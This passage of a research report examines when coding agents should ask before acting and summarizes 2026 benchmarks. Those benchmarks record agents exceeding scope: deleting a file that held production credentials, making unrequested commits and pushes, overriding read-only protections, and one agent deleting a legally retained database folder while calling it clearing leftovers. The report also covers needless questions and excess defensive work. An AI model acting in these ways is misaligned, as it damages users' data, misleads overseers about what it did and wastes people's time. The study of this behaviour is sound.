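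This evidence supports making the three fixes without asking, because only the developer sees a bad edit and can tell the agent to change it. The support for posting replies without asking is much weaker. In those experiments, a wrong answer went only to the user, who could correct it, whereas a wrong reply on a pull request reaches the reviewers before the developer can correct it.

### When in the task to ask

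A question can also come too late to be useful. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at a fixed point in the agent's run. On one set of tasks, agents that learned the missing goal a tenth of the way through succeeded 78% of the time, counting the best of three tries. This fell to 50% when they learned it at the 30% mark, and to 39% at the 70% mark, no better than never learning it. Missing details about which data to use stayed useful longer, until about halfway. The researchers' explanation is that an answer can't help with work already done on a wrong assumption, so it becomes less useful as more of the work depends on that assumption.

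By this reasoning, the agent should raise the design dispute early. If the developer has decided to move the retries into the shared library, the new test and the file fix may belong there too. The agent can wait until the end to ask for permission to push or reply, because none of the local work depends on the answer. Gulati and colleagues did not test questions about permission, so the advice about when to ask for it is an inference from their explanation.

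### Four policies for the seven comments

An agent could apply all this in four ways, which differ mainly in what the developer has to look at when deciding.

| Policy | When the developer decides | What the developer can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask at the start | Before any work | A list of the comments and a plan | Nobody has written the replies yet |
| Act and report | After everything is public | The finished result | Reviewers see mistakes first |
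| Finish local work, then ask once | Before anything is public | The diff and the exact replies | Reviewers wait for an answer |
| Follow standing permission | In advance, perhaps weeks before | A general rule | The rule may not fit these comments |

Asking at the start suits the design dispute, but it works poorly for approving replies because the developer can't catch a misleading sentence before the agent writes it. OpenAI's skill uses an early question more narrowly. The agent numbers the comments that need action and asks the user which to fix, unless the user has already asked for all of them.

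Acting first and reporting afterward works well for the three fixes. It works less well for the replies, because reviewers receive them by email before the developer sees the report. By then, the developer can only correct mistakes in public.

Under the third policy, the agent makes the fixes, runs the tests and drafts an answer to the question about the 30-second wait. It notes that the outdated remark no longer applies and leaves the colleague's branch alone. Then it shows the developer the drafts and the diff, which lists every changed line, and asks once whether to push the changes and post the drafts. OpenAI describes a similar routine in its Codex documentation, where the user asks for fixes to particular comments, inspects the diff, and then commits and pushes when ready. The policy also follows one of Horvitz's principles, that a program should prefer "doing less" but do it correctly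 when there is uncertainty. When LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose the day.

Asking is also more worthwhile when one question covers several actions. Suppose the expected loss from acting without permission is 0.5 minutes for pushing, 0.6 for resolving the threads and 0.6 for requesting another review. Each loss is too small to justify a one-minute question, but together they come to 1.7 minutes, so a single question about all three is worth asking.

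Standing permission avoids the interruption because the user decides in advance. The auto-fix feature in Anthropic's cloud service is a relatively careful version because the user turns it on for one pull request at a time. Claude then pushes fixes it is confident about, but Anthropic says it asks first if a comment is ambiguous or raises a significant architectural issue. In the example, it would probably push the three fixes and stop at the design dispute. AutoGPT's rule has no such exception in its basic sequence, and an agent that applied it to the three fixes would push three times, starting a new round of checks each time.

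Permission can also apply to just a single comment. In August 2025, after feedback from users, GitHub changed Copilot to act on a review comment only if the comment mentions it by name. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) explains that people can now leave notes on a pull request without Copilot treating them as commands. An agent working for a developer needs to make the same distinction. The reviewer who asked for a fix on the colleague's branch was suggesting work to the developer and could not authorize the developer's agent to do it.

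The third policy is the best default for this request, though the agent should also ask early about the design dispute if the answer would change the fixes. This policy interrupts the developer once, but it lets them see exactly what will go out, which keeps *q* high.

### The case for acting at once

Someone who favors acting at once could say that this default leaves the job unfinished, since reviewers can't see the fixes they are waiting for until the agent pushes them. Asking also causes long delays when nobody is there to answer. If the agent asks at six in the evening and the developer reads the question at nine the next morning, the delay is 15 hours. Even if the team loses only one hour of useful time to that delay, *c* is 60 minutes. At *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 1, an unwanted action would have to waste ten hours for asking to be worthwhile.

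The argument for pushing without asking is fairly strong when the branch is the developer's own and a push doesn't deploy anything, because the developer very likely wants the push and loses little if the agent guesses wrong. An unattended agent could reasonably push the three fixes and report that it did. It can also draft the replies for the developer to post in the morning.

The argument is much weaker for the replies and the design dispute, because asking delays only those actions. The agent can finish the rest of the work overnight, so asking wastes the 15 hours only if the agent stops while it waits. The reviewers may not be reading replies at that hour either. If the developer does need replies to go out overnight, giving standing permission before leaving would take a few seconds.

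### Guesses and other people's losses

The rule is only as reliable as the agent's guesses of *p* and *L*. Dong et al. and Nguyen-Hien et al. both get the probabilities from a language model. An agent that has misread the request will probably also overestimate *p*, since both come from the same reading. Small differences in *p* can also change the decision. With *L* = 30, *c* = 1 and *q* = 1, the agent should ask unless *p* is above about 97%, so it would have to tell 95% from 99%.

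Horvitz pointed out that a program doesn't need to calculate anything if its designers or users set the thresholds. A written rule such as "ask before replying to a reviewer" sets such a threshold. The rule will sometimes cause a needless question, but the developer can predict what the agent will do.

Both of those methods count only the user's results and effort, so they leave out losses to third parties. Agency law takes account of the third party as well as the principal and the agent. Suppose a mistaken reply would take the developer 5 minutes to correct. At *p* = 0.9 the expected loss is half a minute, so a one-minute question isn't worth asking. But if 20 people watching the repository each spend half a minute reading the reply, the total loss rises to 15 minutes and the expected loss to 1.5 minutes, so the agent should ask.

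Asking the developer may not help with the comment about the colleague's branch. The developer's login may well allow the agent to push there, but the developer might not know that the colleague is halfway through rewriting that code, and could approve a harmful change even after reading it carefully, so the colleague is the person to ask. For feedback outside the scope of a pull request, GitHub suggests opening an issue that links back to the comment. Opening an issue also notifies people, so the agent would do better to draft it and let the developer decide whether to post it or message the colleague instead.

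## Experiments with vaguely worded requests

To test how well agents make the guesses that the ask-or-act rule depends on, researchers give them harmless requests with missing details and record whether they guess, stop or ask. Most of these experiments are about what code to write, but *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what agents do to branches, issues, releases and running services.

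### One task in 32 wordings

The UnderSpecBench benchmark has 69 tasks from day-to-day software operations, such as closing issues, deleting old branches, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. Each task is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behavior of a tool. The tasks that destroy data, for example, draw on GitLab's accidental deletion of its production database in 2017.

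The researchers varied three things in the wording of each task. The user's intent had four levels of clarity, from a fully stated action to a vague one with little context. The target also had four levels, from a full and unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects. The blast radius had two levels, with the work set either on a contained system or on a shared or production system where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it. Combining these levels gives 32 wordings per task and 2,208 prompts in all.

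Only the wording of the request varied. Each run of a task began in an isolated container with the same files and tools. The agents used real git but simulated versions of services too heavy to run in the container, such as the systems that manage deployments. The researchers turned off permission prompts, so the agent's own judgment was the only check on what it did.

A program then compared the container before and after the run. It recorded a safe success if the agent had performed only the intended action on the intended object. It recorded a wrong target if the agent had changed some other object. It recorded over-scope if the agent had gone further than the task required, for instance by running a broader or more destructive command. A run could be both wrong-target and over-scope, so the two rates can't be added. In every pairing of harness and model, more than four-fifths of the wrong-target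 runs were also over-scope.

When the agent changed nothing, a language model classified the agent's last message as a question, a refusal or a deferral, such as a plan or a dry run. A human checker chose the same label in 85 of 100 cases.

### How often the agents guessed

The researchers tested three models in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and ran two of them again in their developers' own harnesses. In the table, "crossed a boundary" means the run was wrong-target, over-scope or both.

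| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Crossed a boundary, among runs with an action | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
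| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

The paper's abstract gives a boundary-crossing rate of 55.8–67.8%, counting only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the rate is 27.0–46.3%. DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and the most boundary crossings because it nearly always acted. It would probably have ranked first on a benchmark that counted only finished tasks.

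Vague targets caused the most trouble. In runs where the agent acted, safe success fell from 67.9% when the request fully named the target to 8.6% when the target was vaguest, and the wrong-target rate rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. The test itself causes some of this decline, because an agent that acts on "the old one" when several objects are old can only guess. How often the agents still acted is more revealing. Claude Code with Haiku acted in 65.3% of runs with a fully named target and 36.4% with the vaguest, while DeepSeek-v4 acted in 82.9% and 81.3%, respectively.

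Vague intent did less damage, though safe success among runs with an action still fell from 50.9% to 29.4% as the intent became less clear. Ji and colleagues found that agents can often recover from loose wording if the user could mean only one thing. They advise users to name the exact object. For the seven review comments, that would mean adding one sentence to give the pull request's number and say that the colleague's branch is off limits.

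However, a request can name its target without specifying how far the agent should go. Even when the target was fully named, agents exceeded the scope of the request in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted, though some of those requests were vague about the intent.

### Warnings about the consequences

The agents behaved almost the same regardless of how much their actions could affect. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained system and 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. DeepSeek-v4 has more weight in these pooled figures because it had more runs, but no pairing's action rate changed by more than about five points. Refusals rose from 0.5% of runs with contained systems to 1.0% with shared or production ones.

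The ask-or-act rule calls for more questions when a mistake would do more harm. The agents asked steadily more often as the target became vaguer, but Claude Code with Haiku asked in 42.0% of runs at the low blast radius and 47.1% at the high one. That is a small difference, given that the high blast radius is supposed to make a mistake irreversible. The agents behaved more as if they had a fixed confidence level below which they asked, regardless of how much harm a mistake could do.

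Ji and colleagues attribute this to whether each kind of vagueness suggests a question to the agent. If three branches fit the description, the obvious question is which one the user meant. A mention of production signals danger but doesn't point to a missing detail the agent could ask about. Very vague intent may not suggest a question either. Claude Code with Haiku asked in 63.1% of runs at the third level of vagueness but only 49.6% at the fourth.

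Another possible explanation for the blast-radius result is that agents looked around the container and found no sign of danger, because only the request mentioned production and the container stayed the same. So the result is better evidence of how agents treat a warning in a prompt than of how they would treat a real production server.

The researchers suggest that operating systems should block destructive commands or require confirmation, regardless of the model's goal. That could work well for a recursive delete, but it would be harder to apply to a misplaced comment because the comment leaves the machine as an ordinary web request.

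### Issues, comments and remote branches

Eight of the tasks concern collaboration, including closing, labeling and reassigning issues, adding a comment about an investigation, moving a card on a project board and naming the owners of some files. These tasks had the lowest over-scope rate of the nine groups, at 14.4%. The rate was 59.8% for tasks that control deployments and traffic and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, although the last figure is based on few tasks and the researchers treat it as a trend.

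They attribute the gap to what the agent can change in each task. Closing an issue changes one record, whereas editing a routing rule or an alert setting can affect everything that depends on it. This is a good reason to keep permission prompts on for deployments, but a weaker reason to turn them off for comments and issues, because the scoring doesn't account for who saw the mistake. The program records one wrong target whether the agent closes the wrong issue in a repository with 200 watchers or deletes the wrong build folder on a private machine.

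Some of these mistakes also have effects that outlast the run. A wrong entry in the code owners file changes only one object, but GitHub will then notify the wrong people about later pull requests. A program that compares two states of a container can't detect these later effects.

Deleting a remote branch belongs to a different group, repository tasks, which also includes local jobs such as dropping an old stash (changes that git has put aside). The rate for that group therefore mixes mistakes that a whole team can see with mistakes that affect only one developer.

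In each UnderSpecBench task, the user wants a particular operation, and the agent has to work out which object it applies to and how far to go. "Address the comments" creates a slightly different problem, because the developer with seven review comments may not want anything posted at all. Experiments that remove a statement of consent from the prompt come closer to that situation.

Each task has one correct outcome, so an agent that takes a reasonable alternative can lose credit. Asking a question never counts as a safe success, even when it is the best thing to do. The safe-success column is therefore a poor way to rank the pairings. Claude Code with Haiku, for example, scored well below DeepSeek-v4 partly because it asked questions 26 times as often.

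The experiments are also limited by their use of Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, which are small, inexpensive models. A developer would often choose a larger one for this work. The tests also didn't measure the effect of permission prompts or automatic review, which might have stopped some of these actions (the same group tested auto mode separately).

### Whether agents ask without encouragement

Studies of ordinary programming tasks have covered more models, including larger ones. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model shorten 500 real GitHub issues from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, to remove important details. A second model played the user and could supply the missing details. Unless the prompt encouraged questions, the agents almost never asked any, even when the issue had lost most of its content.

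The researchers then gave each agent either the full or the shortened issue, with one of three levels of encouragement to ask questions. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, it asked no questions on 44% of the shortened issues. When it was told that asking was critical to success, that figure fell to 18%, and it asked needlessly on 3% of the full issues. Strong encouragement also cut the share of shortened issues on which Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask from 81% to 10%, but it then asked needlessly on 36% of the full ones. Strong encouragement did little to help the models from other developers. Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly every issue, whether full or shortened, DeepSeek-v2 asked less often, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it fixed the bugs about as well as Sonnet 4. A sentence in a CLAUDE.md file telling the agent to ask when unsure could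 therefore have very different effects depending on the model.

When it was required to ask questions, Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its success rate on the full issues. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. They needed about four questions per issue, compared with six for Qwen 3 Coder.

It makes sense for an agent to read the code before asking questions, because some gaps in a request show up only during the work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five such gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. An agent that asks all its questions about review comments before opening the code would probably also miss some important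 questions.

All four models that Trinh and colleagues tested did badly when they had to decide for themselves what to ask. On the programming tasks, the models solved 67–85% when given all the information, counting the best of three tries, and 1–9% when they had to ask for it. The size of this drop reflects a strict test, which an agent could pass only by finding every gap. The agents asked about 23.5% to 36.2% of the gaps in the programming tasks, a measure that is easier to interpret.

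The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. A prompt that helps an agent spot gaps would do little for a model that already detects them but still submits an answer.

### What a question tool adds

Some harnesses give the model a dedicated tool for asking the user questions. Ji and colleagues suspect this explains the most striking difference they found between harnesses, where Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but 10.5% in OpenCode. They did not test this by adding or removing the tool, and the two harnesses differ in other ways, including their system prompts.

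Codex-5.1-mini asked more questions in OpenCode than in Codex but crossed a boundary about as often, in 32.2% of all runs compared with 32.6%. The share of safe successes was lower in OpenCode, at 15.5% compared with 25.3%, and the share of deferrals was lower too. The extra questions seem to have come mostly in cases where the model would otherwise have acted correctly or stopped.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from real programming tasks to make 100 vague versions. They ran the same agents on these versions with and without `ask_user`, a tool for asking questions of a language model that played the user. A task again counts as a success if at least one of three tries worked.

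| Model | Original tasks | Vague, no tool | Vague, with tool | Trials in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 improved a great deal because it used the tool. The other three models mostly didn't use it and gained little or nothing. Across all the benchmarks in the study, a judging model flagged unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which GPT-5.2 asked any. In about a third of the vague versions, agents reliably worked out the missing detail without needing an answer.

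Vague references may be more dangerous than missing details. Agents sometimes noticed when Pu and colleagues deleted a detail completely, but they often made a confident and wrong assumption when a phrase like "the file" replaced it. "The comments" is similarly vague. Because it seems to specify which comments are meant, an agent may never consider whether it includes the outdated remark or the request about the colleague's branch.

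Agents ask fewer questions when the prompt discourages interruptions. In a test on tasks that use outside services, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 trials when the prompt said the user was waiting to answer. It asked 124 when the prompt said the user was busy and should not be disturbed over minor details. Asking also helped less, raising average progress by 16.7 points instead of 25.6. The July 2026 passage in Claude Code's prompt, which told the model that the user was not watching and could not answer, might suppress questions even more strongly.

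Another approach is to have a separate agent notice missing information. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on vague issues from 61.2% to 69.4%, and the system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that filters out unnecessary questions and uses each answer to decide whether to ask another. With the same model, it found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code or the open-source harness OpenHands. It also improved on the alternatives with all the newer models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

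### Training agents to ask

Training can also make models ask more and better questions. In *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025), extra training on examples raised the share of good questions on small programming problems to 51.9%, more than double the share without it.

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an open model to find the functions that a vague bug report referred to. They counted a session as sparing the user effort if the model asked only questions the user could answer easily and did not give a wrong answer without first asking. Before training, the model did this in 43.7% of sessions. The figure was 42.5% after training that rewarded only correct answers, and 75.6% after training that also rewarded considerate questions and following the user's preferences. Both trained versions were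 about equally good at finding the functions, so measuring correctness alone would not have revealed the difference.

The reward also has to discourage the model from interrupting the user with useless questions. Trinh and colleagues gave a model 0.3 points for each question that identified a real gap and deducted 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated, so asking raises the expected reward only when a question has more than a one-in-four chance of identifying a gap. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on programming tasks, which suggests that it had learned something fairly general about noticing gaps.

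A few well-chosen questions can help a coding agent as much as a larger number. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to write questions for a separate coding agent. The agent solved 22.4% of vague issues without questions and 41.6% when given the full issue text. It solved 35.6% when GPT-5 wrote 5.1 questions per issue, and 36.8% when the small model wrote 3.0. The small model's training included a reward for asking questions a user could answer. A user can usually supply an error message, for example, but may not know the order in which the program's internal parts run. Without that reward, success fell to 24.4%, only slightly better than asking no questions.

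All of this training concerns missing facts about the task. None of it rewarded a model for asking whether it could push a commit or post a reply, and the success measures would not have detected an unwanted commit or reply. The improvement may carry over to asking for permission, as it did from databases to programming, but an agent can know what reply to write and still not know whether the user wants it posted.

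Nearly all the users in these experiments were language models that had the full specification and answered immediately. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports on real people using an assistant, though not a coding agent. Those who answered clarifying questions felt better understood and more satisfied, and they reported less need to double-check the result. They did not rate the answers as significantly more useful. If developers react the same way, they may read an agent's diff and proposed replies less carefully after it has asked them good questions.

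## Experiments that count actions nobody asked for

An agent can overstep even when the request gives it everything it needs. In 2026 several groups tested this by giving agents harmless tasks that they could finish properly, then counting the extra actions they took. An extra action is overeager if it goes beyond the scope of the request and the agent takes it to help. In May, *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Overeager-Bench, the first benchmark devoted to such actions.

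### How Overeager-Bench works

An action *a* is overeager under the benchmark's definition if

*a* ∉ *A* and (*W*(*a*) ≠ ∅ or *R*(*a*) ∩ *S* ≠ ∅).

Here *A* is the set of actions the prompt explicitly or implicitly authorizes, *W*(*a*) is what action *a* changes, *R*(*a*) is what it reads, and *S* is a predefined list of sensitive places, such as the user's command history. An unauthorized action counts as overeager if it changes anything or reads something sensitive, but only talking about an action, such as deleting a file, does not count.

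To apply this automatically, the researchers gave each scenario a set of traps, which are rules that a program can check after the run, such as "this file is gone". The program reads a log of the agent's shell commands, the harness's record of edits, and snapshots of the folder from before and after the run. A run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one trap.

Qu and colleagues wrote 101 starting scenarios in 24 categories, which range from deleting too much in a cleanup to disabling a login check so that a test passes. They generated five variants of each scenario and kept 500 of the 505. They ran 15 pairings of harness and model on all 500, for about 7,500 runs.

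Before including a scenario, the researchers checked that it could separate cautious from careless behavior. They scripted three imaginary agents, one cautious, one moderate and one overeager. The less careful agents had to trigger every trap that a more careful one did, and the overeager agent had to trigger at least one trap that the cautious agent avoided. In one scenario, the cautious script deletes temporary files and triggers nothing, the moderate one also deletes an old database file and triggers one trap, and the overeager one deletes two whole folders and triggers both traps.

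This check rejected no scenarios, since the five discarded were all duplicates. It also doesn't guarantee that a scenario will lead a real agent to do something nobody asked for. In a repeat of the benchmark, no agent did so in four of the 24 categories.

Two people also relabeled 50 of the runs. They found no overeager runs that the program had missed, but six of the 25 it had flagged were false alarms. All six came from one category, where an empty folder triggered a faulty rule. That category accounted for 11 of the 62 runs flagged for one Claude Code pairing in the repeat, so some published rates are probably a little too high.

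### A cleanup that destroys credentials

In the paper's main example, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. `scratch.tmp` and `.DS_Store` (which macOS creates automatically) are trash. `README.md` and `notes.txt` are ordinary project files. The fifth, `.env.old`, looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of the production database's address and a secret key.

A careful agent would delete the two trash files and ask about the rest. Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five. The cleanup counted as a success because the trash was gone, but the run also triggered three traps, including a critical one for the lost credentials. When the researchers compared four harnesses on this folder, three deleted `.env.old`. As with the vague targets in UnderSpecBench, the request doesn't identify the files to delete.

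### Removing the statement of scope

Qu and colleagues suspected that a prompt that spells out the agent's limits tests whether the agent can read them, rather than whether it can judge for itself what it may do. They prepared 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one contained a block headed "Scope of consent", and ran both in Claude Code with three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Overeager, scope stated | Overeager, statement removed |
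|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The paper's abstract reports the rise from 0.0% to 17.1% as a result for Claude Code, which was running GLM-4.6, a model from Zhipu AI rather than Anthropic. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%, or from three scenarios to twelve. The increase was statistically significant for all three models, and since nothing else in the prompt changed, this is good evidence that the statement itself made the agents more careful.

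The size of the effect is much less certain. The rate in the MiniMax runs without the statement was 21.1%, but it was 6.6% when the researchers repeated those runs on a differently generated set. In the main benchmark, where the wording, files and distractions varied as well, GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4% of runs when the prompt didn't mention scope and 11.8% when it listed what was off limits. The 2.6-point gap is too small to distinguish from chance.

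The researchers attribute the smaller effect to dilution by the other features, but varying those features evenly should make an average effect harder to detect, not smaller. It is more likely that the 76 scenarios were unusually sensitive to the statement, and the paper calls the larger figure an upper bound.

Explicit limits can also fail to stop an agent. In one run, GLM-4.6, running in OpenHands, deleted a whole folder even though the prompt specified what was out of scope and a README in the folder included an instruction not to delete it. The folder contained a database file that the company was legally required to keep. The agent described the deletion as clearing up leftovers.

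Other experiments also found that stated limits help. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) measures unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, such as testing far more than the user wanted. Removing a stated limit raised the rate of excess work in all eight configurations, by up to 68.7 percentage points. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested a limit written in a CLAUDE.md file. Without it, three recent models overrode the protection on a read-only file in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. When CLAUDE.md prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions.

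A developer who wants only the code fixed can therefore add "don't push or reply" to the request. This probably helps, though how much depends on the model.

### The same model in different harnesses

Overeager-Bench ran three of its models in all four harnesses. Sonnet 4.6 was 25 times as likely to be overeager in Claude Code as in OpenHands.

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
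|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Qu and colleagues call OpenHands an "ask-to-continue" harness and attribute its low rates of unrequested actions to asking before it continues. If they are right, this strongly supports asking first, especially since OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the other harnesses.

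However, the experiment didn't isolate the effect of asking. The researchers turned off confirmation in every harness, including OpenHands, so no permission prompt could have stopped an action. Their scoring records traps and completed tasks but not how often the agent asked a question. The harnesses also differ in their tools, time limits and standing instructions. For example, a later version of the OpenHands prompt, which *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) quotes, requires the agent to disclose that an AI helped with text that people will read, such as a pull-request comment. Any of these differences could have lowered the rate. A proper test would vary only whether the agent asks, within one harness.

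The headline rate also gives a stray file the same weight as a lost password. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 was overeager more than twice as often as GLM-4.6, but its total severity score was less than half as high, and it triggered 14 critical traps while GLM-4.6 triggered 39. A team mainly worried about serious damage would rank Sonnet 4.6 above GLM-4.6, reversing the order given by the headline rate.

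### Pushes to a branch under review

The benchmark's catalog of 55 kinds of action includes eight for git. Each entry specifies whether the action always needs explicit authorization, never needs it, or needs it only when destructive. Pushing is in the last group. An unauthorized push to `main` is out of scope, but one to a feature branch (a branch created for a single piece of work) is not. In the repeat of the benchmark, the 30 git scenarios detected out-of-scope actions in 1.7% of runs in OpenHands, 3.3% in Claude Code and 14.0% in Gemini CLI.

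The distinction works well for a branch that nobody else is using, where a bad push wastes little time and a later commit can reverse it. The distinction is stricter than the default in Claude Code's auto mode and looser than "Executing actions with care".

The benchmark's general rule suits a branch under review much less well. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that some agents answer reviewers' comments there with new commits and replies. Each push changes code that a reviewer may be halfway through reading, and it may also set off notifications and workflows. An agent that pushed an unfinished fix there would not break the rule.

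The rule also doesn't account for who owns the branch. In the seven-review-comments example, the developer's branch and the colleague's branch are both feature branches, so a push to either would be in scope unless the scenario had its own trap. It would be better to base the rule on who owns the branch and whether anyone is reviewing it.

### SNARE and the reversed ranking

A second benchmark from largely the same researchers, also published in May 2026, ranked the harnesses very differently. *SNARE*, by Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), found that 19.51% of 10,000 runs were overeager, across 20 pairings of harness and model. The rate ranged from 4.80% for GPT-5.3-Codex in Gemini CLI to 57.20% for GLM-5 in OpenHands. OpenHands now had the highest average, at 36.16%, compared with 14.60% for Claude Code. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate for OpenHands was 42.80%, up from 1.1% in the first benchmark,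 although both papers used version 0.59 of OpenHands.

The main reason is probably the scoring. SNARE counts a run as overeager if a trap fires or if any file has been added to or removed from the folder by the end. The second rule catches damage that nobody thought to set a trap for, but it also counts runs where the agent leaves a test script behind or creates a file the user would have been glad to have. SNARE's trap logs alone show average rates of 1.6% to 6.5%, so most of the 19.51% seems to come from the file rule.

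SNARE also tries to provoke overeager actions. Its scenarios combine the 24 categories with five ways of expressing permission: saying nothing, allowing the action explicitly or by implication, and forbidding it explicitly or by implication. These hints may appear in the prompt, a README or a pull-request template. As results come in, a program favors the combinations that have produced overeager actions most often, while testing every category at least 15 times. It also adds one or two pressures to each run, such as a claim that a demo is five minutes away.

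One of these pressures is the sentence "Feel free to clean up anything else". An agent that then deletes more files could fairly claim to have permission, yet the file rule counts the run as overeager. Of the 26 scenarios that most consistently led to overeager runs, 11 contained text that explicitly or implicitly allowed the action. Qu and colleagues therefore call their figures elicitation rates and warn that these rates don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

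Harness differences accounted for 56% of the explained variation, model differences for 21%, and particular combinations of the two for the rest. Both benchmarks suggest that the harness matters a great deal, but they rank different harnesses first, so neither is a sound basis for choosing one.

SNARE's main example shows how a private mistake can become public later. The user asked the agent to move a database to a new layout. In all four harnesses, the agent opened a file of production credentials and copied the live connection details into the migration script. Nobody else can see them at that point, but developers typically commit migration scripts, so a later push that the user approves could publish the credentials.

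### Unrequested commits in SWE-Misbehavior

Unrequested actions are easier to identify when the task is very narrow. The benchmark *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) contains 7,427 such tasks, built from 115 real repositories. In each, the agent has to complete, run or test one function, move a function to another file, or delete a file. The researchers tried 1,000 of these tasks on each of ten pairings of a coding agent with an older model, such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored the results on 11 measures, some of which, such as syntax errors, are unrelated to scope.

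When the task was only to run or test a function, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 left unrequested files behind in 79% of cases, and OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder did so in 78%. These results make it more plausible that SNARE's file rule mostly flags scratch files. When GPT-5 completed functions in OpenHands, it also altered the functions' existing descriptions, which it should have left alone, in 59% of cases.

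A measure called environment integrity covers unnecessary changes to the agent's surroundings, such as installing a package or running an unrequested git checkout, reset, commit or revert. On tasks that involved running or testing a function, the rate of such changes reached 53% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in OpenHands and 28% for Claude Code. In one example, the user asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete a single function. It did, but it also installed packages, edited a test file, and then staged, committed and reverted changes in git.

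The 53% can't show how often agents made unrequested commits, because there is no separate rate for git. The scores also come from a language model whose reliability on this measure is doubtful. Its labels matched human labels in 92.5% of a sample of 200 runs, but its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.01. Do and colleagues explain that violations were rare in the sample, so the model could match the human labels most of the time by flagging almost nothing. That may well be true, but the comparison still gives no evidence that the runs the model flagged contained real violations.

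These commits were also local, so nobody else would see them until a push.

The researchers also tried to reduce the misbehavior. Adding written rules to the prompt, such as an instruction to limit changes to what the task requires, had little overall effect. The average rate across all measures rose from 12.8% to 13.0% in the smolagents harness and fell from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. Giving the agent only the rules and specialized tools that suited each task lowered the averages to 6.1% in smolagents and 12.3% in OpenHands. One of these tools can replace only the body of a single function. In OpenHands, however, the agent could still get around the specialized tools by using the ordinary editor or shell.

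### Few tasks with a human audience

All three benchmarks use a boundary that the researchers drew, and a user might draw it elsewhere. *OverAct* (2026), a benchmark about access to private data, distinguishes the scope that follows from the literal words of a request from the scope a particular user would prefer. It does not claim that exceeding the literal scope always goes against the user's preference. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the problem by giving each of its 648 tasks both a proper but laborious solution and a tempting unauthorized shortcut, so an agent never needs the shortcut to complete the task.

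A more serious gap for pushes and comments is that the tasks rarely involve other people. Overeager-Bench can record a pull-request comment or a closed issue, but only 25 of its 500 scenarios concern communication. In the repeat, it recorded unrequested actions in at most 4.0% of the runs of these scenarios in any harness, which was a single run. The low rate is only slightly reassuring, because the researchers acknowledge that their logs can miss changes made through a remote service. SNARE includes a decision about commenting on a public pull request and another about a rejected push. SWE-Misbehavior has no task with a remote repository or a reader.

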